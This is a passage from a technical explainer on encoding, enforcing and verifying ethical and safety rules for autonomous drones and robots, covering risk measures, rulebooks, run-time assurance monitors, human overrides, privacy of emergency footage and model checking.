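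The designer can choose a different risk measure for each rule. Suppose any injury on the two routes would come from an impact of 40 joules, and set γ to 0 for both injury and privacy:

| Risk measure | What it calculates | Gardens | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The average over all outcomes | 0.00008 J | 0.00012 J | Gardens |
| Value at risk (VaR), 99.9% | The lowest level that the violation stays within at least 99.9% of the time | 0 J | 0 J | Road |
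| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), 99.9% | The average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes | 0.08 J | 0.12 J | Gardens |
| Worst case | The largest possible violation | 40 J | 40 J | Road |

The drone chooses the road under both VaR and the worst case, but neither measures the risk well. VaR, as set here, leaves out any injury with a probability below 0.1%, even a death. The worst case is the same whether the chance of an injury is one in ten or one in a million. CVaR with γ at 0.2 joules is more sensible. It allows a risk of up to 5 in a million for a 40-joule impact, but only 2.5 in a million for an 80-joule one.

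In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement. Avoiding a collision ranks first and staying in lane ranks second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no ranking between the two. The collision metric is the square of the impact speed.

| Action | Chance of collision | Violation if it happens | Expected violation | Other rules broken |
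|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move one metre sideways | 0 | – | 0 | Staying in lane |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. The method accounts for this by letting the probabilities depend on the vehicle's behaviour. A drone's designer would need to do the same if people tended to walk towards a drone that slowed down.

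The best action depends on the settings:

- With VaR at 99.9% and a collision threshold of 0, the car keeps going.
- With a stricter percentile, it brakes hard, or moves sideways if the lane rule accepts a one-metre deviation.
- With the worst case and a collision threshold from 175 up to, but not including, 225, it slows gently.

The last result is a reason for caution about worst-case measures, since slowing gently has nearly eight times the expected violation of continuing. Moving sideways may also be less safe than it looks, because the example has no oncoming traffic. In the real incident that inspired it, a car swerved around a person and hit an oncoming vehicle.

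Wongpiromsarn proves that if any trajectories stay within every threshold, all of them are optimal and no others are. The rulebook therefore does not rank the safest of them above the rest. A designer can correct this by adding a second injury rule, with a threshold of 0, at the bottom of the rulebook. The drone would then choose the safer of two routes that are otherwise equally good.

### Searching for a manoeuvre under uncertainty

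The March paper compares trajectories that a planner has already produced. Wongpiromsarn's September follow-up, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, searches for a good one, using simulations to estimate the risks. The method first puts the rules in a total order. For each rule, starting at the top, the software does the following:

1. It divides the possible manoeuvres into boxes and estimates the risk q of the manoeuvre at the centre of each box.
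2. It calculates the lowest risk possible anywhere in the box, q − L × radius, where L limits how quickly risk can change between similar manoeuvres.
3. It discards boxes that cannot match the best manoeuvre found so far.
4. It splits the widest remaining box that still needs refining and repeats the process until time runs out or every remaining box is within the threshold.
5. It passes the surviving manoeuvres to the next rule.

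The software can stop at any time and report how far from optimal its answer might be on each rule.

In the main test, a simulated car merges between two others on a motorway. In order of priority, the rules are to avoid collisions, not to make the car behind brake hard, to keep a three-second gap and to drive comfortably. The first three use conditional value at risk (CVaR), calculated from 200 simulated reactions by the other drivers. The starting manoeuvre exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 and the comfort threshold by 0.6. In about 22 milliseconds, excluding the simulations, the software found a manoeuvre that exceeded only the comfort threshold, by 0.40.

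A score of 0 means that the risk is within the threshold, so the car can still break the rule in some outcomes. The collision rule averages the worst 5% of outcomes, which is 10 of the 200, and allows an average overlap of 1.5 centimetres, so a single simulated crash with a 15-centimetre overlap would pass. The gap rule allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of outcomes, which leaves an average gap of one second instead of the intended three.

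Two hundred simulations are also far too few to compare the drone's two routes. Distinguishing a risk of 2 in a million from one of 3 in a million would take about 20 million simulated flights per route, and even then the difference would be only twice its standard error. The method's guarantees assume that the risk estimates are exact, and the paper leaves sampling error to future work. An operator would probably need to combine failure rates from testing with a map of where people are, and should not let the drone act on differences smaller than the error in those estimates.

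### When finite weights reproduce a strict order

Where a strict order is appropriate, such as above the accepted risk, a designer may still want to use a weighted sum because it is faster to compute. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) work out when the two methods give exactly the same answer. The weighted sum is J + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, where V₁ is the top-ranked violation and J is a performance measure, such as lost time, that the strict method minimises last.

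For convex problems, in which any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible and the costs have no separate low points, the team describes the set of weights that work. In effect, each weight has to outweigh whatever the lower-ranked goals could gain from a violation, but it does not have to be hugely larger than the next weight.

Suppose the drone gets its best video from 3 metres away but must stay at least 10 metres from people. Let the loss of video quality at distance d be (d − 3)². At 10 metres, moving closer initially reduces this loss by 14 units per metre, so a penalty of at least 14 units per metre inside the limit keeps the drone at exactly 10 metres.

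A squared penalty cannot do this because a very small violation adds almost nothing to it, as with the car controller described earlier. With a penalty of w(10 − d)², the best distance is 10 − 7/(1 + w), which is always less than 10 metres. Even a weight of 69 leaves the drone 10 centimetres too close. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that no finite weight makes a squared penalty enforce the limit exactly if the drone would otherwise cross it, though the violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w.

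Similar reasoning applies to the choice between the two routes, although it is not a convex problem. Any weight above 600 million person-seconds per injury leads the drone to choose the gardens, as the strict order does. If the risks differed by only one in a billion, the weight would have to exceed 600 billion, so here too weights need bands to match a strict order on every flight.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their method on simulated driving with three tiers of rules: safety, legal and comfort. They could calculate suitable weights for 11 of 14 scenario types. In nine of those, the calculated weights were nearly equal or in a ratio of about 2:1:1, whereas the team's usual weights were 1,000, 100 and 10. In two scenario types from a separate set, the comfort weight needed to be at least about 89, so the usual 10 was too low.

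No single set of weights was valid at every sampled moment in any of the 14 types. When the team sampled one journey every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 sets were still valid at the next sample. This appears to be mainly because the rules limiting the car kept changing. A designer who checks a drone's weights in one situation therefore cannot assume they will reproduce the strict order a moment later.

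As a precaution, the team had the software switch to the strict method when the pattern of broken rules no longer matched the one for which they had calculated the weights. This check caught only 55% of the cases in which the weights were no longer valid. The software used the strict method 35% of the time and took a median of 6.1 seconds per step, compared with 10.85 seconds for the strict method alone and 1.14 seconds for weights alone. All three are too slow for a moving car or drone, although the team had not optimised the code. The proofs also assume known outcomes, and Hajieghrary and colleagues leave uncertain outcomes to future work.

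## Building overrides and enforcing rules in flight

A ranking changes what a drone does only if some part of its software applies the ranking during the flight. That software can act at three points:

| When it acts | What it does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Discards plans that break a hard constraint | Removing every route through closed airspace | It may discard every plan |
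| During the choice | Compares the remaining plans by rank | Ethan, or a rulebook | It relies on predictions of what each plan will do |
| After the choice | Checks each action just before the aircraft carries it out, and blocks or replaces it | Arkin's ethical governor | A blocked drone still has to do something |

Filtering and comparing plans are not enough, because someone may walk into view after the drone has chosen its route.

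Arkin's "governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, was software that sat between a military robot's planner and its weapons. It checked first that firing would break no prohibition in the laws of war, then that the mission's orders required the robot to fire, and it blocked the shot if either check failed. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) insisted on the second check because they considered permission alone inadequate for lethal force.

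Blocking a forbidden action works for a weapon because holding fire is always possible. A drone in flight has no equivalent neutral action, since even hovering drains the battery, so a designer should pair every ban with an alternative action.

### A rule layer that runs during the flight

SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built for their care robot, can add actions as well as block them. It repeats four steps:

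1. **Monitor:** it converts sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use, such as `personNearby`.
2. **Analyse:** when a condition changes, it runs one step of a formal model of the rules to find which ones apply.
3. **Plan:** the model produces a list of obligations, with any time limits and fallbacks.
4. **Execute:** it translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's own task manager, which puts them ahead of the tasks it had already planned.

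The model is an abstract state machine, a program that describes a system as a set of named values and the rules for updating them. Developers can check the model before use and then run it on the robot without rewriting the rules by hand.

The firefighting drone's 10 °C test, which GSSI Robotics logged, shows one full pass through the loop:

| Stage | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Camera starting, person nearby, 10 °C, strong wind, battery not critical, alarm not ringing |
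| Model step | 40.33 milliseconds |
| Obligations | Go home: true. Sound alarm: false. Do nothing: false |
| Time limit | None |
| Result | "Enforcement applied" |

The answer is correct under Rule 4. But the log doesn't record which rule or clause caused the return or what the drone did next, and an investigator would need both.

Translating a rule into code can also change its meaning. The code behind the log turns Rule 3's five-minute ban on going home into a duty to go home after five minutes. This has no effect while Rule 3 is switched off, but switching it on would require the drone to abandon the fire.

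"Unless" causes trouble here too. De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last true clause takes priority, but their published code reaches a clause only if the conditions of all earlier clauses also hold. For Rule 4, that code gives the same result as Troquard and colleagues' translation, an alarm on a hot day with nobody nearby. A more worrying example is the care robot's rule that suspends an exercise session and alerts a nurse if the user has a physical problem, but only if the user has also done too few repetitions and already received encouragement. Someone who finished every repetition in pain would just see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this sequence to avoid needless interruptions and leave severe problems to the robot's main program.

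In a test of nine care-robot rules on 750 cases with random conditions, the software produced the expected obligations every time. This shows that the software applies its model correctly. The test could not reveal a faulty detector, because simulated conditions replaced the robot's sensors, or a misread rule, because the expected answers followed the same interpretation of the rules as the code.

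Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The whole loop added at most 104 milliseconds and 76.1 on average. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 76 centimetres in that average time. The formal model accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds. In a further 5,500 tests on artificial rule sets, the model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it averaged only 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the biggest published one considered.

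The hardware is a bigger concern because the rule layer ran on a workstation connected to a small robot by Wi-Fi. A drone would have to carry the rule layer on board, or it would lose access to its rules whenever it lost its radio link. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet apply time limits, so it could not enforce Rule 2's two-second deadline. The rule layer also relies on the robot's own task manager to carry out the obligations, and can do nothing if the task manager fails.

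### Safety monitors that take over from the planner

Run-time assurance deals with that last problem by cutting off software that misbehaves. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269 for short, sets out a design for aircraft with functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way, such as a planner that uses machine learning. It surrounds the untrusted planner with four trusted parts:

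- An input manager checks the sensor data.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits.
- Recovery functions, such as a landing routine, supply commands that keep the aircraft safe.
- A switch passes on either the planner's commands or those of a recovery function.

The standard uses two boundaries. When the aircraft crosses the inner one, the monitor hands control to a recovery function. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the system has failed. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch control and recover.

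For a drone approaching closed airspace at speed v, a simple estimate of the gap is:

d = vt + v² / (2a) + e

Here t is the reaction time, a the braking rate and e the possible position error. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 4 metres per second squared and an error of 3 metres, the drone needs 16.5 metres at 10 metres per second and 32.6 metres at 15. A fixed gap of 20 metres is enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one. F3269 allows boundaries that change during the flight.

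If the gap is very wide, the monitor will interrupt flights that were never in danger. ASTM warns that pilots come to see an overcautious system as a nuisance. The designer also has to prevent control from switching rapidly between the planner and the recovery function, for instance by keeping the planner disconnected until the drone is 5 metres inside the inner boundary.

The aircraft may operate only where a monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that designers must fill any gap in this coverage or keep the aircraft out of it. The firefighting drone should not enter a narrow, crowded street if it could neither land there safely nor leave safely after a motor failure. They also state that the trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed, so adding a geofence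 (a virtual boundary) built to a lower standard does not make a risky planner acceptable.

One cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach populated areas. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests on small drones with monitors that ran independently of the autopilot and could trigger a contingency response automatically or through the pilot. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) proposes similar monitoring for the altitude, speed and location limits on which an authorisation depends.

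### NASA's moral compass

Two monitors may call for different manoeuvres at the same moment. F3269 requires a priority scheme for such cases but leaves the designer to set the priorities. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe the NASA component that handles these conflicts, called the "moral compass". It gives control to the monitor that reports the most serious consequence, and it ranks safety above the mission where necessary and human life above the aircraft.

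Skoog reports in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* that flight tests of the first version began in May 2017. The software had to choose among following waypoints, staying out of a no-fly zone and avoiding a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog lists resolving these conflicts as an accomplishment but does not give the number of flights or failures.

The design for the second version adds monitors for avoiding people and protecting "privacy and personal space". NASA reports that the pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests of the later software, so the team tested it extensively in simulators instead. The completed flights therefore support using a ranking to choose between collision avoidance and airspace limits, but they are not evidence that the software can rank privacy.

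Skoog's slides classify a collision in the air as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. That is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over empty land, but a crash in a crowded square could kill someone. The consequence assigned to a collision should depend on where the drone is as well as on which monitor reports the danger.

A drone that responds only to the most serious concern can also break other rules needlessly. If it can avoid a chimney by turning either way, it might still choose the side with a no-fly zone. The second design includes a list of "non-viable" manoeuvres, which could prevent this.

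### Who may override what

Auto GCAS, the system that stops US fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, is a useful model for limiting an override. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system must notify the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends, record data about each manoeuvre and let the pilot interrupt it. It must not activate during a landing or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on.

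For the firefighting drone, a designer could set these limits:

| | Safety monitor | Fallback | Human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | The monitor, without the planner's agreement | The autopilot, after a fault such as a lost link, or the operator | A named operator or pilot |
| What it suspends | The planner's commands and any soft constraint that blocks the recovery | The mission, and waiting periods such as Rule 3's | Only the rules named in the command |
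| How long it lasts | Until the drone is safely back inside its limits | Until the drone lands or the operator resumes the mission | A fixed time, such as two minutes |
| What the drone logs | Sensor readings, limit crossed, manoeuvre, start and end | Cause, action chosen, alternatives rejected, route | Person, rule, reason, start and end |

Safety monitors and fallbacks don't normally need to suspend the camera rules. A drone can dodge a helicopter without recording anyone. If it needs its camera to find somewhere to land, it can process the images on board and delete them immediately.

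### When a fallback makes things worse

A "return home" command can be unsafe if conditions have changed since take-off. Suppose the direct route back is 600 metres long and crosses the square, where a crowd has gathered to watch the fire. A detour round the square is 1,500 metres. At 8 metres per second, the direct route takes 75 seconds and the detour takes 188. If the battery failsafe reserves only enough charge for the direct route, the drone will not have enough left for the detour when it detects the crowd.

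The reserve should cover the longest route the drone may have to take. The drone should also keep a list of landing places within reach and check each one with its thermal camera before descending. It needs enough charge to reach a second place if the first is occupied.

When the link is lost, the drone can't reach the operator, so every rule that needs the operator's input must have a default. Nobody is watching the video either, which removes the main reason for filming, so the drone should go back to the thermal camera. If the operator suspended a privacy rule just before the link failed, a timer on the drone has to end the suspension because nobody can cancel it. These defaults will matter more if aircraft start to fly routinely without a link, which is one aim of NASA's work on this software.

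### Human commands and the force of habit

Arkin and colleagues would never let a robot set aside a fundamental legal or ethical limit by itself. A human might do so when facing an "imminent catastrophe", after being warned and explicitly accepting responsibility. In Arkin's design, each constraint has its own on-off marker, so an override can suspend one and leave the others in force. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that military lawyers would receive a message to review later, in the hope of discouraging illegal attacks.

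A civilian drone can use the same principle with lower stakes. The operator could suspend a soft constraint, but a hard one only where the law allows the operator to, as it does in some in-flight emergencies. A narrow command such as "film for two minutes despite Rule 4" is better than a switch to manual control that disables every rule. Camera limits can stay active even in manual flight.

Operators who see many false alarms may start to override all of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 camera starts in cool weather, the sensitive person detector sent the drone home 290 times, and 100 of those returns were needless. Now suppose the operator cancels a share h of the sensitive detector's returns without looking. The number of cases of wrongful filming becomes:

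10 + 190h

At h = 0.16, the total is about 40, the same as for the strict detector with no overrides. An operator who cancels one return in six therefore removes the benefit of the better protection.

The company should count overrides by rule and by operator. The rule needs rewriting if most overrides of it are justified, and the operator needs retraining if most are not. More confirmation screens may not help, because ticking boxes can become a habit too. Arkin and colleagues, for example, have the operator tick a box before each mission for every obligation to use force.

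The drone could also ask a person to resolve a conflict instead of waiting for an override. Urgency decides the medication example in *Normative conflict resolution*, and it is also a good test for when a drone should ask. If the drone can hover safely for a minute and the operator usually answers in 20 seconds, it has time to ask whether to film, but if a helicopter is ten seconds away, it has to act without asking. When it does ask, it should say what it will do if it gets no answer.

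### Filming in an emergency without keeping the footage

Imagine a worker may be lying in the warehouse's loading bay. Smoke and hot metal make the thermal image useless, so the operator orders two minutes of video. A passer-by stands in front of the bay for 40 seconds with their face clearly visible.

Filming the passer-by is easy to defend because it could save a life, no less intrusive method would work, and the passer-by loses little. Once firefighters have carried the worker out ten minutes later, those reasons no longer support keeping the passer-by's image, because nobody needs it to find the worker. Article 5 of the GDPR also lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require, so the company needs a new purpose or has to delete the footage.

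There may be a reason to keep the video. It could help establish how the fire spread or whether the drone acted properly, and immediate deletion would let a company destroy evidence of its own mistakes. These are good reasons to keep pictures of the building with the passer-by blurred. They may also justify sealing the original for a short time, accessible only to someone outside the flight team. But a person has to make that decision on its own merits, because the emergency that justified the filming is over.

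An emergency override should therefore treat filming, transmitting, storing and sharing as separate permissions. In SLEEC, the rule for storage could be:

`when DeletionDue then DeleteFootage within 10 minutes unless retentionApproved then SealFootage`

The software checks `retentionApproved` only when the rule is triggered, so if the end of the emergency triggered it, an approval five minutes later would have no effect. Setting `DeletionDue` for 24 hours after the flight would give someone time to decide whether to keep the footage, which the company could encrypt until then.

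### Changing the rules in service

SLEEC@run.time can load a new model of the rules while the robot is running, without any change to the rest of its software. The warehouse company could add a rule for a street festival in minutes, but someone could introduce a conflict just as quickly. The company should rerun the checks for conflicts and gaps before each update and record which version of the rules each flight used.

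Autili and colleagues want to go further and have drones negotiate ethical preferences during operation. Designers would write "meta-requirements" for how a drone acquires and updates preferences and handles disagreements, instead of fixing the preferences themselves. The drone would also record its reasons for each trade-off.

Their best argument is that some conflicts appear only in operation, such as when a community event brings people to a place that is usually empty. A ranking that stakeholders agreed on in January may also be wrong during nesting season.

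A negotiating drone would be harder to check, though, because nobody can test every preference that might emerge from a negotiation. It would also have trouble including passers-by, who cannot negotiate in the two seconds after a camera starts. An operator or an organised group could submit preferences designed to get its way. Autili and colleagues list manipulation and the representation of people who are only indirectly affected among their open questions. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest a similar extension for the care robot, where negotiation is more realistic because the user is present and can answer.

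Fixed, checkable rules are the better choice for drones at present, but they need not be the same on every flight. Much of the variation Autili and colleagues describe, such as season and location, is known before take-off. The company could negotiate with residents on the ground and offer, say, three settings for each of four preferences, which makes 3⁴ = 81 rule sets. LEGOS-SLEEC checks a system in under a minute, so checking all 81 would probably take less than an hour and a half. Residents could propose new settings later.

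The drone should change settings only on the ground. Two rule sets with no internal conflicts can still clash if the drone switches between them in flight, for example if the first contains Rule 3 and the second contains RuleA.

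## Verifying that the drone obeys its rules

Consistency checks compare the rules with one another and leave out the drone's software. A rule set without a single conflict is of little use if the program ignores it. Anyone judging the firefighting drone has three separate questions to answer:

| Question | Usual evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software follow the rules? | Model checking and software tests | Faults in the rules themselves |
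| Do the rules express what stakeholders want? | Stakeholders' verdicts on concrete cases | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Does the model match the real aircraft? | Simulation and flight tests | Conditions that never arose during the tests |

Engineers usually call work on the software question *verification* and work on the stakeholder question *validation*. A drone can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, its software might apply Rule 4 exactly as written, but the rule might let the drone film passers-by on a hot afternoon. A proof that the software applies Rule 4 may also assume that the person detector never makes a mistake.

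### Searching every case

Model checking is an automatic search through every state of a mathematical model for a run that breaks a stated property. In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied it to the decision-making software of a simplified uncrewed aircraft. They chose three of the UK's Rules of the Air:

- Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision.
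- Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- Do not taxi without permission.

The two rules about turning can require opposite turns. Suppose the aircraft is near an aerodrome when its navigation software requests a new heading and its sensor reports another aircraft ahead. The program should avoid the collision first. To test the method, the team planted an error that removed this priority. In simplified form, the two programs behave like this:

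| Aircraft ahead? | New heading requested? | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Straight on | Straight on |
| No | Yes | Left | Left |
| Yes | No | Right | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right, then left |

The programs differ only in the last row, so a tester who tried each alert separately would find nothing wrong. The model checker found the error when it checked a property of this form:

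□(objectApproaching → turningRight)

The symbol □ means "at every moment", like G in signal temporal logic. The software starts from the initial state and follows every event that could happen next. It evaluates the property in each new state, and goes back to try another branch when a run ends or returns to a state it has already visited. If the property fails, the software reports the events that led to the failure as a *counterexample*. In the 2011 model, alerts could arrive at any time and in any order, so the search covered timings that a tester might not think of.

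Such searches quickly become slow as facts are added. Twenty true-or-false facts have about a million combinations, and each additional fact doubles that number. The team's first program, a list of simple if-then responses, took milliseconds to check against each rule. A more capable version, with 44 plans and explicit beliefs and goals, took minutes or hours.

The properties of the more capable version concern what the program *believes*. One requires that if the program believes an aircraft is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own aircraft is heading right. An aircraft whose sensor missed the other one would satisfy this property even if the two were about to collide.

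Webster and colleagues then had the program account for the other pilot's intentions. If the approaching aircraft banks to its left, turning right would make a collision more likely, so the program turns left. This breaks the first rule as written, so the team had to change the property to allow it. The change is reasonable because a good pilot would also turn left. But a developer can make almost any failed check pass by weakening the property, so the person responsible for the norm should approve each change.

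### What the proof about Ethan covers

Dennis and colleagues checked Ethan, their program that picks the plan with the least serious violations, in the scenario where another aircraft approaches head-on. The other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, so the search covered every order in which Ethan's plans might succeed or fail.

The team verified one property for each of the four concerns. The one for hitting objects on the ground (φ₃) is:

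□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate({φ₃, φ₄}))

B means "Ethan believes", and φ₄ stands for hitting another aircraft. If the plan that Ethan picks risks hitting objects on the ground, every plan it has not yet tried must risk hitting either objects on the ground or an aircraft. Together, the properties establish that Ethan picks a plan that violates a concern only when every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

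These four properties do not cover Ethan's whole ranking. Once turning left has failed, Ethan should prefer returning to base over an emergency landing, which risks the same collision and two lesser violations. A faulty program that chose the landing would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also violates the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that Ethan always picks the most ethical plan. A designer would need to check those too.

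They call the work preliminary. They had to add beliefs to Ethan to state the properties. These beliefs were used only for verification, but they could in principle affect how the program runs. They also leave open how well the method would work on a larger program.

### Why stakeholders' approval is not enough

All these proofs take the ranking as given, so they cannot show that stakeholders share it. Asking stakeholders to approve the rules could help, but *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a case where this could easily have failed. A smart home had to respond to a fire at night. Its developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They also adopted the principle of double effect, under which a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. People could not see to leave without the lights, so the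 lights were a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

Each line of that model looks reasonable, and many people would have approved it. A similar rule for the firefighting drone, such as "never use an intrusion on privacy as a means", also sounds decent, but it would stop the drone from filming the loading bay to find a trapped worker, because the filming is the means of finding the worker.

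Concrete cases expose such mistakes better than a list of rules does. In one check, an aircraft making an emergency landing had to choose from whichever of four places were available, which were a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty road and an empty field. Model checking covered every combination of available places and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft used the road only when the empty field was unavailable. There are only 15 combinations with at least one place available, so stakeholders could review each by hand. This kind of check depends on people agreeing about the right answer in each case, which is easier for an empty field than for the two ways out of the closed airspace.

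### Checking the firefighting drone's design

Getir Yaman and colleagues compared their rules with a simplified design for the drone's control software. The design works like this:

1. Read the wind and the temperature.
2. If the wind is not strong and the air is above 35 °C, start the camera.
3. While filming, check every second for people and for a low battery, and sound the alarm if someone is nearby.
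4. If the battery becomes critical and the charge is too low to continue, go home.

A tool turned the design into the same notation as the rules. For each rule, the model checker FDR took every possible run of the design, kept only the events that the rule mentions, and tested whether the rule allows that sequence at those times. The design satisfied Rule 2, which requires an alarm within two seconds. It broke Rule 3, which forbids going home for five minutes after an alarm:

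| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The camera starts at 36 °C, with someone nearby and the battery low |
| 0 s | The alarm sounds |
| 1 s | The battery becomes critical and the drone sets off for home |

A counterexample doesn't show whether the problem is in the design or the rule. Here the rule was at least part of the problem, because waiting five minutes with a critical battery could end in a crash. A later check used the nine rules from the experts' review, where Rule 3 applies only to alarms that sound while the battery is charged.

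Only two of those nine rules applied to this design, because the others involved functions it lacked, such as spraying water. The design satisfied the modified Rule 3 but broke Rule 13:

`when BatteryCritical then GoHome unless personNearby and temperature > MAX_TEMP then SoundAlarm`

One of the two rules requires the drone to sound its alarm if its battery becomes critical in great heat with someone nearby. The design sent the drone straight home without checking again for people, so Getir Yaman and colleagues concluded that the design had to change. Checking both rules took 14 seconds.

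A third possible cause of a failed check is a design limit that conflicts with a rule. In the study's dressing robot, an engineer had given the software one minute to reach a support operator after a fall. This conflicted with a rule that gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt at dressing. An expert decided that the one-minute limit was too strict, and the engineers had to relax it in their design.

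A passed check needs as much scrutiny as a failed one, because a drone can pass when the rule never required anything of it. The firefighting design starts its camera only above 35 °C, where Rule 4 requires nothing, so it could hardly break Rule 4 even if the programmer had badly misunderstood it. The designer should confirm that each rule requires something in at least one run of the model.

Rules without deadlines are also easy to pass. If the battery becomes critical before filming starts, this design ends its program. Rule 13 requires the drone to go home but sets no deadline, so under the paper's definition a drone that never goes home should still pass. Adding "within 1 minute" to the rule would expose the fault.

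Getir Yaman and colleagues warn that a realistic model may have too many states to search, partly because FDR is not optimised for models that include time. Their own drone has a handful of sensors and one short program. For larger designs, they suggest mathematical proof, simulation and testing as alternatives. A designer can also check a model that leaves out details irrelevant to the rule, but must justify leaving them out.

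### Comparing the model with the aircraft

Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the 2011 work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Some properties came from the Rules of the Air, and others from interviews about airmanship, the good judgement that the written rules leave to pilots.

The figure of twenty-three overstates the result. Three separate rules about collisions became the same formula, under which a program that believes an intruder is near will eventually switch to emergency avoidance. The formula sets no time limit, so the switch could come too late. The proofs also assume that the sensors, the route planner and the flight controls all work.

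To check the rule that the drone must stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft, the team needed a model with positions and speeds. In the model, an intruder flew straight at the drone, which turned right when its sensor detected the danger. The model checker tried 1,001 sensor ranges between about 16,700 and 20,000 feet, and the rule held every time.

The team then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator, using the longest sensor range:

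| | Closest distance to the intruder |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1,129 feet |
| Model with gradual turns | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The original model was too optimistic because its aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulator's aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second. The remaining 109-foot gap between the corrected model and the simulator may come from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn. The gap did not change the result for the 500-foot rule, but a 900-foot rule would have passed in the corrected model and failed in the simulator.

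Model checking found a mistake that the simulated flights had missed. The program received a fuel reading at three points in each mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and might approve a route using the wrong one. The simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel, so the error never affected a flight. The model checker found the error after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. Confirming the repair took almost two hours because the search could no longer stop at the first failure.

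A less detailed model can sometimes find such errors when a more detailed one misses them. Webster and colleagues point out that if the intruder in a realistic model never approaches head-on, the search never reaches the code for avoiding it, whereas a crude model that switches the alert on and off arbitrarily does reach that code. They recommend using several models at different levels of detail.

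A flight simulator is a model, so the firefighting drone also needs test flights. Developers usually begin by connecting the real flight computer to a simulator, then fly the drone over empty ground, and finally at the site. They can put a dummy in the loading bay, cut the radio link and start a flight with a nearly flat battery. These flights can reveal problems that neither kind of model contains. For example, Rule 2 is satisfied once the loudspeaker sounds, but a person standing under the drone may not hear it over its four rotors.

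### Planners and detectors that learn

Software can search Ethan's short list of plans, but a planner that uses a neural network has no such list and may respond differently to two almost identical pictures. Recent designs limit what the learned part can do instead of trying to prove that it is always right. In the 2026 design that uses a language model to order the steps of a task, the autopilot keeps its own failsafes. In the Constitutional Controller of 2025, the network only estimates how far the drone will stray from its route, and separate software applies the rules.

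Model checking can support this approach. The designer treats the planner as a component that may request any action at any moment, as the 2011 model did with alerts. If the rule layer and safety monitor still keep the drone within its limits in every run, the result holds for any planner the company installs, now or later. It does not show that the drone will ever put out a fire, since a planner that requests only forbidden actions would also pass.

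The approach has a weak point, because the rule layer itself relies on a learned person detector. No monitor can protect someone whom the drone has not detected. The company therefore has to measure the detector's errors, and a convincing measurement takes more tests than people often expect. If a detector misses nobody in n independent tests, the miss rate is below p with 95% confidence when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

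It takes 59 tests without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The company would have to repeat the tests for each group of people it measures separately, and again for conditions such as smoke. A hundred frames of the same person are not a hundred independent tests.

European guidance on such evidence is still being developed. EASA (2026) expects developers to show that a machine-learning system works safely within a declared range of conditions, and that the data behind it represent those conditions. It also expects them to test the system's robustness and monitor it after it enters service. For the person detector, the declared range might be daylight, light smoke and heights below 40 metres, and the drone should not rely on the detector outside that range.

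EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025 and a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning used to assist people or work in a team with them. It leaves reinforcement learning, generative AI and knowledge-based systems for later. A person detector trained on labelled pictures fits the proposal well, but a planner that learned by trial and error or is built on a language model does not. Even an explicit ethical reasoner such as Ethan may count as knowledge-based AI and be left for later.

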